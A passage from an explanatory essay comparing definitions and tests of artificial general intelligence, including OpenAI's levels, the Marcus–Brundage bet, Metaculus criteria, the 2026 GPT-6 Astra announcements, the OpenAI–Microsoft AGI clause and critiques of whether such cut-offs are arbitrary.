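| 2: Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools | A program that proves theorems but can't chat |
| 3: Agents | Take actions | A driverless taxi that can't solve a physics problem |
| 4: Innovators | Help with inventions | AlphaFold, which helps scientists design drugs but can't book a flight |
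| 5: Organizations | Do the work of an entire organization | A family bakery where nobody has a doctorate |

An early objection to the scale was that its stages are different applications of AI rather than levels, and that nobody knew which would come first. Running an organization, such as the bakery, mostly takes coordination, and many organizations operate without anyone who would qualify as a Reasoner, so AI might be able to run an organization before it reaches the Reasoner stage.

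OpenAI presumably meant the scale for general-purpose models, so the taxi and AlphaFold may not be fair counterexamples. Astra is a better one. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, which sounds like Level 4. But it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench. The reported descriptions of the levels don't specify how reliable a Level 3 agent has to be. If it has to be reliable, Astra reached part of Level 4 before finishing Level 3. If it only has to take some actions, Astra passed Level 3 easily, since it booked a tennis court in OpenAI's demonstration.

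With five stages, there are 32 (2^5) combinations of passes and failures. Only six fit a scale of levels: no passes, Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, and so on up to all five. A system with any of the other 26 combinations has no clear place on the scale. If it passes Levels 1, 2 and 4, one person might call it Level 2 and another Level 4.

The scale has done better as a forecast. Chatbots became popular in 2022, the first reasoning models followed in 2024, companies began selling agents widely in 2025, and AI produced major new mathematics in 2026. OpenAI listed the stages in this order, although it had a large influence on what the industry built next.

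Goldman points out that AGI is missing from the list. The Decoder equates the definition in OpenAI's charter with Level 5, but the match is loose. No individual can do the work of a car manufacturer, so a system that could would be far beyond human level. A bakery is also an organization, and an AI that could run its accounts, orders and advertising might still be worse than people at most economically valuable work.

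### The comparison with driving automation

Morris and colleagues modelled their levels partly on the levels of driving automation published by the engineering association SAE International. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver keeps watching. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car never needs a person to take over within its permitted area and conditions, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

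These are not strictly levels either. A Level 4 taxi may work only in a few cities, while a Level 2 car can help its driver on motorways across a continent. SAE warns that a higher number doesn't mean a better or more sophisticated system. Developers can also skip a level. After its test drivers stopped paying attention, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gave up on cars that hand control back to the driver and went straight to Level 4.

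The driving levels are still useful because each one defines what the person in the car has to do. At Level 2 they have to watch the road, and at Level 4 they can sleep. The performance levels for AGI don't define the user's role, so a manager who learns that a system has moved from Competent to Expert still doesn't know whether to check its work. Morris and colleagues' separate autonomy scale is closer to the driving levels because it describes how people and the system divide the work.

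### What each cut-off requires

Cut-offs for AGI differ in what they count and how strict they are. In late 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, bet at odds of 10 to 1 on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks they had chosen by the end of 2027. According to AGI Society, they regard eight out of ten as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

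Seven of the tasks are things that some people do at work or for fun:

- follow a new film and explain its characters and plot
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without making things up
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

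The other three are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, with little or no human help. Hardly anyone can do even one of these. A reader commented under the announcement that these tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and Forrester makes the same objection.

The eight-of-ten rule weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A system that passes all seven of the easier tasks still needs at least one of the three prizewinning feats. If it had an independent 10% chance at each feat, it would have a 27% chance of reaching eight (1 − 0.9³). If it failed one of the easier tasks, it would need two of the three feats, and its chance would fall to about 3%. Passing therefore depends heavily on the three tasks that have least to do with ordinary human ability.

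Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two questions about the arrival of AGI. The easier one is about "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

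The harder question also has four requirements. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, assemble a detailed model car from its instructions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also average at least 90% on a large multiple-choice exam, with no subject below 75%.

Some of these criteria are outdated, even though they look exact. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, last took place in 2019. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* adds that people disagree on what counts as passing a Turing test, and that even ELIZA, a simple 1960s program, sometimes convinced people it was human.

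| Scheme | Cut-off | How someone would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | At or above the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Test skilled adults on an agreed list of tasks, which does not exist yet |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Compare the system with workers in many occupations |
| AGI Score | 100% | Grade the system on every ability |
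| DeepMind's profile, lower standard | Above the median on all ten faculties | Test a representative sample of adults |
| DeepMind's profile, higher standard | At the 99th percentile on all ten | Test a much larger sample of adults |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Ask human judges |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | All four requirements | Run two exams, a game and a Turing test |
| Metaculus, general AI | All four requirements | Run two exams, a robot assembly task and a Turing test |

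Burnell and colleagues don't call either of the DeepMind profiles AGI, so those two rows are only candidates for a cut-off. None of the eight rows clearly includes the requirements of all the others. A system that remembered nothing from the previous day could meet the harder Metaculus criteria, but it could not get 100% on the AGI Score. A system that did get 100% might be unable to assemble a model car, as those criteria require.

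### Astra as a test case

In September 2026, two executives announced the arrival of AGI without using any of these cut-offs. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and told reporters that people might come to see it as the arrival of AGI. Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

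Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." It was his second such declaration that year. The first time, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were coming.

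Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, which doesn't make it false. The bigger problem, as AGI Society points out, is that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester criticizes Marcus for helping to develop the AGI Score and then directing people to the ten tasks in his bet. The two standards are very different. The AGI Score compares AI with a well-educated adult, while the ten tasks include writing something worthy of a Pulitzer, which most well-educated adults will never do.

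AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades, including the Turing test, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and Levels of AGI. It could list only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't account for. It concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

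The most impressive result in the comparison is Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserves its reasoning. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalisation" and added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". TNW reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

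This caution is convincing because ARC Prize designed the test and could have gained attention by declaring that a machine had reached AGI on it. AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures how well a system reasons about and adapts to new problems, which is only part of human intelligence. He doubts that there will ever be a single test for general intelligence.

Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do alone, though faster. This is weak evidence against AGI, because most of the cut-offs don't require a system to do anything that people can't. Stronger evidence would be a task that Goertzel can do and Astra can't, such as remembering next month what he learned today.

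### Which cut-offs public evidence can settle

If a rule requires success on every item, one clear failure is enough to rule a system out, while showing that it passes requires results on every item. Public evidence can therefore settle whether Astra would reach an AGI Score of 100%, even though nobody has published its total. Astra would fall short because it would lose the points that Hendrycks and colleagues give for long-term memory storage, unless graders counted its notes.

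The same weakness would probably put Astra below the human median for learning or memory, so it would fail to meet both DeepMind standards. This is less certain, because a DeepMind profile would count any built-in memory aid.

Astra very probably does not meet the standard in OpenAI's charter. Even the best newer agent did worse than professionals on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, which excludes all physical work.

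The bet between Marcus and Brundage is harder to judge. *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces Marcus's comment on Astra's release, in which he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That was already doubtful for video games, given Astra's results on games it had never seen. Astra also formalized OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but the task in the bet requires formalizing arbitrary proofs. Astra may well have passed several of the ten tasks, but there is no good public evidence that it passed eight.

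Of the Metaculus requirements, the exams are the easiest to check, and Astra should pass them easily. Assembling the model car is much harder, and nobody appears to have tried it. Astra had trouble fitting even one puzzle piece into its slot with a real robot, and a detailed model car has many small parts.

That leaves Competent AGI. Without an agreed list of tasks, public evidence can't show whether Astra has reached this level. Its poor memory doesn't rule it out, because a system can fail many tasks and still meet the standard of "most tasks".

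Even published scores can be unreliable near a cut-off. TNW reports that a Fortune reporter compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found five changed figures. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% later the same day, and then 4.2% again. If the cut-off for reliability had been 3%, Astra would have failed, passed and failed again without any change to the model.

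### What depended on the cut-off

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave the cut-off for AGI large financial consequences. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* explains that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. The board's decision could therefore deny Microsoft access to the most valuable technology it had helped to fund.

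The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too vague to settle a dispute over that much money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have to meet both conditions.

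The profit condition has little to do with generality. Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody thinks its advertising software is AGI. A general system could also fail the condition if competitors offered similar systems and drove prices down. The condition makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI's technology could repay them. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, made public in court, support this interpretation. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that the company was aiming for a $92 billion return on about $13 billion.

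The profit test was also harder to check than it sounds. Accountants can measure profits a company has earned, but the reported wording refers to an ability to earn them. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI could declare "sufficient AGI" on this basis. It adds that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Some Microsoft executives had thought the original clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft was so far behind in AI in 2019 that it signed anyway.

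The two companies then made their agreement depend less on a declaration of AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel verified one. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved had not changed, but didn't give the definition. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced terms with fixed dates instead of terms that depended on a declaration of AGI.

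| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| OpenAI's use of other cloud companies | API products only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | All products on any cloud |

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. It says the payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this wording that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Brockman confirmed this at the Astra briefing, according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract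 and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

If OpenAI had released Astra in March 2026 and formally declared it AGI, the panel would have had to apply the contract's definition, and its verdict could have ended the payments to Microsoft. But by September, Brockman could talk about the AGI era without affecting either company's rights.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, have also proposed a different milestone, which is to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" at that point instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. This goal is easier to test than AGI because other scientists could check the system's discoveries. But unless OpenAI says beforehand how good the research must be and how much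 human help it allows, it can choose the cut-off after seeing the results.

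## Whether these definitions are arbitrary, and whether that matters

Critics often say that verdicts about AGI are arbitrary. Their objection amounts to this argument:

1. A verdict is arbitrary if equally defensible choices would reverse it.
2. Choosing different tasks, comparison groups, weights or cut-offs does reverse verdicts about AGI.
3. Therefore, such a verdict reflects the choices and not the system.

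Some verdicts do reverse in this way. GPT-4's bar exam result moved from the edge of Expert to below Competent when the comparison group changed, and GPT-5 falls above or below the halfway mark to AGI depending on the weights. But both results are near a cut-off, so they don't establish the argument, which is about verdicts in general.

### Borderline systems and clear cases

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the objection as broad as possible. They imagine someone dividing all thinking into types of task, weighting the types, and combining a system's results into one score, such as 3.56. They think another, about equally plausible model of intelligence would always give a very different one. They also consider it anthropocentric to favour the tasks and environments that suit people. Humans can't sense electric fields in water or calculate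 a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and would fail at almost anything in the deep sea.

A different score doesn't always mean a different verdict, though. Suppose testers consider three defensible options each for the tasks, the comparison group, the weights and the cut-off, which makes 81 schemes (3^4). A chess program would fail all 81, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that such programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. A system that could learn and do everything that any human can would pass all 81. If a third system passed 45 and failed 36, its verdict would depend on the scheme, and publishing only one of the results would be misleading.

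Even in a borderline case, the verdict depends partly on what the AI system can do. The decathlon, for example, uses tables to convert times and distances in ten events into points. At the 1984 Olympics, Daley Thompson finished one point short of the world record, but when officials introduced new tables the next year, the same performance became the record. Both sets of tables were defensible, so the record was arbitrary in the argument's sense. It still depended on how fast Thompson ran and how far he threw, and no sensible tables would have given it to an untrained athlete.

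The phrase "equally defensible" also excludes many choices. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adopts four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. To be close to ordinary usage, a definition of intelligence must apply to an average person and must not rule out every non-human in advance. The first of these conditions counts against requiring a system to be above the human median on all ten abilities, since most people would fail. Wang admits that researchers weigh the four requirements differently, so the requirements narrow the disagreement but don't end it.

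The purpose of a definition further narrows the choice of cut-off, and a cut-off that suits one purpose can be a bad choice for another. A regulator who wants early warning of dangerous systems should prefer a low cut-off and accept some false alarms. Two companies whose contract depends on whether AGI has been reached need a rule that both can check, even if it means they identify AGI late.

The systems people argue about are not clear cases. In February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argued that AGI had arrived, based on several tiers of evidence instead of one test. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. Todd reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in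 five years. Both sides knew roughly what the models could do, so much of their disagreement was probably about the standard for AGI.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, explains why such differences matter more than people once expected. If AI had progressed smoothly, as a child does from preschool to university, it would have met the various definitions at around the same time. Suppose a system's ten abilities all have the same score and improve by 10 points a year. The system would meet a definition that requires 60 on every ability two years before it met one that requires an average of 80. But if nine abilities are at 95 and long-term memory is stuck at 0, the average is already 85.5, so the system meets the second definition but won't meet the first until its memory score reaches 60.

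### Whether general intelligence is one thing

Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist, writes in *Science* that most cognitive scientists see intelligence as a complex mixture of general and specialized abilities, mostly adapted to a particular evolutionary niche, rather than as a quantity on a single scale. She adds that many also doubt that its "cognitive" parts can be separated from the body, the emotions and social life.

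Mitchell's history of the term supports the charge that these definitions are arbitrary. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and his examples of what it would do included reading Shakespeare and greasing a car. Researchers later learned that building a robot to fold laundry was much harder than beating people at chess, and they narrowed the definition to cognitive tasks partly for that reason. There are better reasons for leaving out physical work, such as the fact that people who can't move are still intelligent, but they don't seem to be why the definition changed.

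If Mitchell is right, an AGI Score of 57% is not an amount of anything. It could still be useful, as decathlon points are, even though throwing a javelin and running 1,500 metres are different abilities. Her objection is strongest against claims that one system has "twice the general intelligence" of another, and much weaker against a cognitive profile, which keeps the abilities separate, or a rule that counts how many tasks a system can do.

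In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. He suggests that claims to be approaching AGI should therefore be about how models' scores correlate. That would be an odd way to define AGI, because a group of weak models would qualify if their scores rose and fell together, and nobody could assess a single system on its own, however versatile it was.

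Krakauer also cites a finding that supports the case for test batteries. When researchers built batteries independently, the general factors they found in people correlated at above 0.95, so the choice of battery made little difference to how people ranked. Nobody appears to have shown the same for rival definitions of AGI, and two definitions could rank systems in the same order but have different cut-offs for AGI.

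### AGI as a goal and as a milestone

Some critics object mainly to what people do with the idea of AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six problems that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the same word for different goals and wrongly believe they agree.
- Vague goals lead to experiments that no result could refute.
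- Researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
- Money, fashion or luck determines the goals instead of their merits.
- Developers of "general" tools put off deciding what the tools are for.
- Experts in other fields and the people affected have little say.

They recommend setting specific goals, pursuing many goals instead of one, and involving more people in choosing them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly calls for democratic ways of deciding what machine intelligence should be.

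A published battery with a stated cut-off would reduce the first two problems, because readers could see what a claim means and how it could prove false. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that Levels of AGI helps separate disagreements about goals from those about predictions and risks. They say they can't rule out a definition that avoids all six problems, but they doubt a better definition would be enough, because the word has acquired so much cultural significance. "Intelligence" and "generality" sound useful for everything, so anyone seeking money or power can attach their own hopes or fears to them.

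Two executives' announcements in September 2026 support this, since both proclaimed AGI without using any of the precise definitions available. This is a good reason not to organize a whole field around the word, but it doesn't imply that any particular test result is arbitrary. Researchers could publish the same results without mentioning AGI.

In May 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different criticism in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which was a real milestone because everyone could see that it worked and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Electricity and computing took decades to spread through the economy, and AI will also need new products, training and laws. They also argue that a system's danger depends on how much power people give it as well as on what it can do.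 A company's announcement that it has built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that each of the usual ways to define AGI has a serious flaw. If the definition is based on effects on the world, nobody can apply it until the effects arrive. If it is based on how a system works inside, researchers can't easily check whether a system meets it. If it is based on test results, developers can improve the results without making the system more useful. They imagine a system that can find any webpage and run any program. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess engine, and it might meet some definitions of AGI while failing at many ordinary jobs.

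Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the label is a poor guide to action, and a hospital would learn much more by testing a system on the hospital's own work. But some thresholds could matter before a technology spreads. If an AI system could improve itself without human help, its developer would need to take precautions even if no other company had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they may be wrong about self-improvement and want early-warning systems for it. They also note that AGI and self-improvement could each arrive without the other. This is a reason to test for specific dangerous abilities instead of waiting to decide whether a system is AGI.

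### Definitions that measure something else

Other researchers think a battery of human tasks measures the wrong thing, however carefully its designers choose the tasks. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two people reach the same chess rating, one after 200 games and the other after 20,000, they would score equally on a chess test, but the first would be far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Developers can make a system skilled at familiar tasks by giving it enough training data, so a high score on those tasks may show little about how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

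Chollet's definition still requires someone to choose the tasks and set up the test. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are unsure whether the ARC tests do more good than harm, because the tests encourage developers to chase high scores. Chollet has suggested that AGI will be here when it is impossible to create benchmarks that are easy for people and impossible for AI. This rule is attractive because it doesn't depend on any one test, but failing to find such a benchmark may only mean that nobody looked hard enough.

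Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, an intelligent system has limited computing power and must respond in time and cope with new information whenever it arrives. *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that testers should ask whether such a system would achieve its goal if the future were consistent with its past experience, rather than whether it actually does. For example, a driver from a hot country who skids on ice for the first time may have adapted perfectly well to every road they had ever driven on, but a driving test on ice would not show this.

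To apply Wang's definition, testers would have to know what a system has experienced, but AI companies rarely publish all their training data. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, proposes giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which is closer to how people judge animals and human experts. That seems right for most practical purposes, since a passenger on an icy road needs a driver who can handle ice, even if inexperience would excuse a skid.

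*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) builds on Wang and describes AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan useful experiments. It defines one system as more adaptable than another if the first can complete every task the second can and at least one more. This comparison needs no weights but, like a cognitive profile without a total, it leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

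Bennett also argues that judging software by itself is pointless, because its success depends partly on the hardware and the environment. Testers face the same problem when they decide whether a harness is part of a system.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor think this describes the state of the world rather than a property of a system. For example, an AI can't do the whole job of a medical researcher if society refuses to let it experiment on people. They also point out that automated work becomes cheaper and people move on to other tasks. If a system can do 60% of all work, measured by what people are paid for it, and the price of that work falls to a tenth while nothing else changes, the system then does only 13% of all work by value (6/46). It would no longer meet the charter's definition, because automation had lowered the price of the work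 it does. Using the prices of a fixed year would solve this, but the charter doesn't specify one.

These definitions disagree partly because they concern different properties, just as one car can be faster than another but less fuel-efficient. The disagreement shows that "AGI" is ambiguous, but it doesn't show that a result under any one definition is arbitrary, as long as whoever reports the result says which definition they used.

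### Conventions that can improve

Early thermometers also depended on conventions. Their makers marked two fixed points, such as the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water, and divided the distance between them into equal steps. Mercury and alcohol thermometers made this way agreed at both points but could differ by several degrees in between. In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely with one another. William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) then defined a scale that did not depend on any particular substance.

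Defenders of AGI tests can hope for similar progress. So far, the history of temperature gives them a reason to keep improving the tests, but not to trust the current results. Wang partly agrees with researchers who say that many scientific concepts get good definitions only after the research has matured. But physicists could correct their thermometers because temperature is a single property that obeys laws, and Mitchell objects that general intelligence may not be. The comparison is more promising for narrower abilities. If several independent tests of long-term memory began to rank systems similarly, that would be evidence that they measure something real.

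A convention can also be useful without becoming more accurate. A country that lets people vote at 18 could reasonably have chosen 17 or 19, but a fixed age stops officials from deciding for themselves who seems mature enough. Wang notes that AI researchers always have some working definition, even if they reveal it only through the goals and tests they choose. An unstated definition is no less arbitrary and is much harder to criticize. But when a definition is stated as a number, readers may forget that people chose the number.

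### A framework for judging definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes a way to judge the definitions themselves. It rates each one as low, partial or high on five criteria and deliberately gives no total:

- whether competent people could test it and agree on the result
- whether it requires breadth across areas fixed in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions
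- whether it says if a system has to act on its own initiative
- whether it specifies the standard or comparison group
- whether results remain comparable when the definition changes

| Definition | Testable | Breadth | Initiative | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching or beating people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
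| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| AGI Score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's skill acquisition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The definition in the first row could support the claim, given a favourable choice of tasks. The AGI Score also refers to a well-educated adult, but it does not support the claim because it requires the adult's whole range of abilities. The claim sounds convincing because it combines the first definition's easy test with the AGI Score's demanding standard.

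Chollet's definition did not support the claim either, but this result is out of date. It relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Astra has since done far better on unfamiliar games.

Some of the ratings are too generous. The AGI Score gets "high" for testability, although it was published without figures on how often graders agree, and "high" for its standard, although its cut-offs refer to several groups. Levels of AGI gets "high" for breadth without listing any tasks. By the paper's own rules, all three ratings should probably be "partial". The criteria are good questions to ask about a definition, but the table doesn't rank the definitions reliably.

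The framework also includes an unscored audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from its results, who certifies them, who can challenge them, and who may change the rules. A government might base a law on a threshold that a foreign company wrote and can revise. Aguilera Briones wants governments to be able to examine and contest an imported definition of AGI and refuse changes to it, but doesn't think every country needs its own.

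One objection is that the framework is just another set of debatable choices. Aguilera Briones replies that it doesn't decide whether any system is AGI, that anyone can apply or amend it, and that no standard could meet a demand for complete neutrality. This is a fair defence of the framework's openness, but it doesn't support the ratings. The same person designed the criteria, chose the definitions and rated them, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has tested whether independent raters would agree.

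### What a scheme should publish

For a verdict about AGI to carry weight, readers need enough information to tell whether reasonable changes would reverse it. A scheme should publish:

- the tasks, or the rule for choosing them if they are private, before anyone tests the system
- how testers recruited the comparison group, how its members scored, and how many of them would pass the same cut-off
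- the exact model, harness, tools and settings, and how much the results varied between runs
- the weights and cut-off, the reasons for them, and which reasonable alternatives would reverse the verdict
- how often independent graders disagreed
- who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who checked it, and how others can challenge it
- every revision, with earlier systems retested under the new version

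None of the three main schemes publishes all of this, though the AGI Score comes closest. Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues could ask ten people to grade the same model separately and publish all ten scores.
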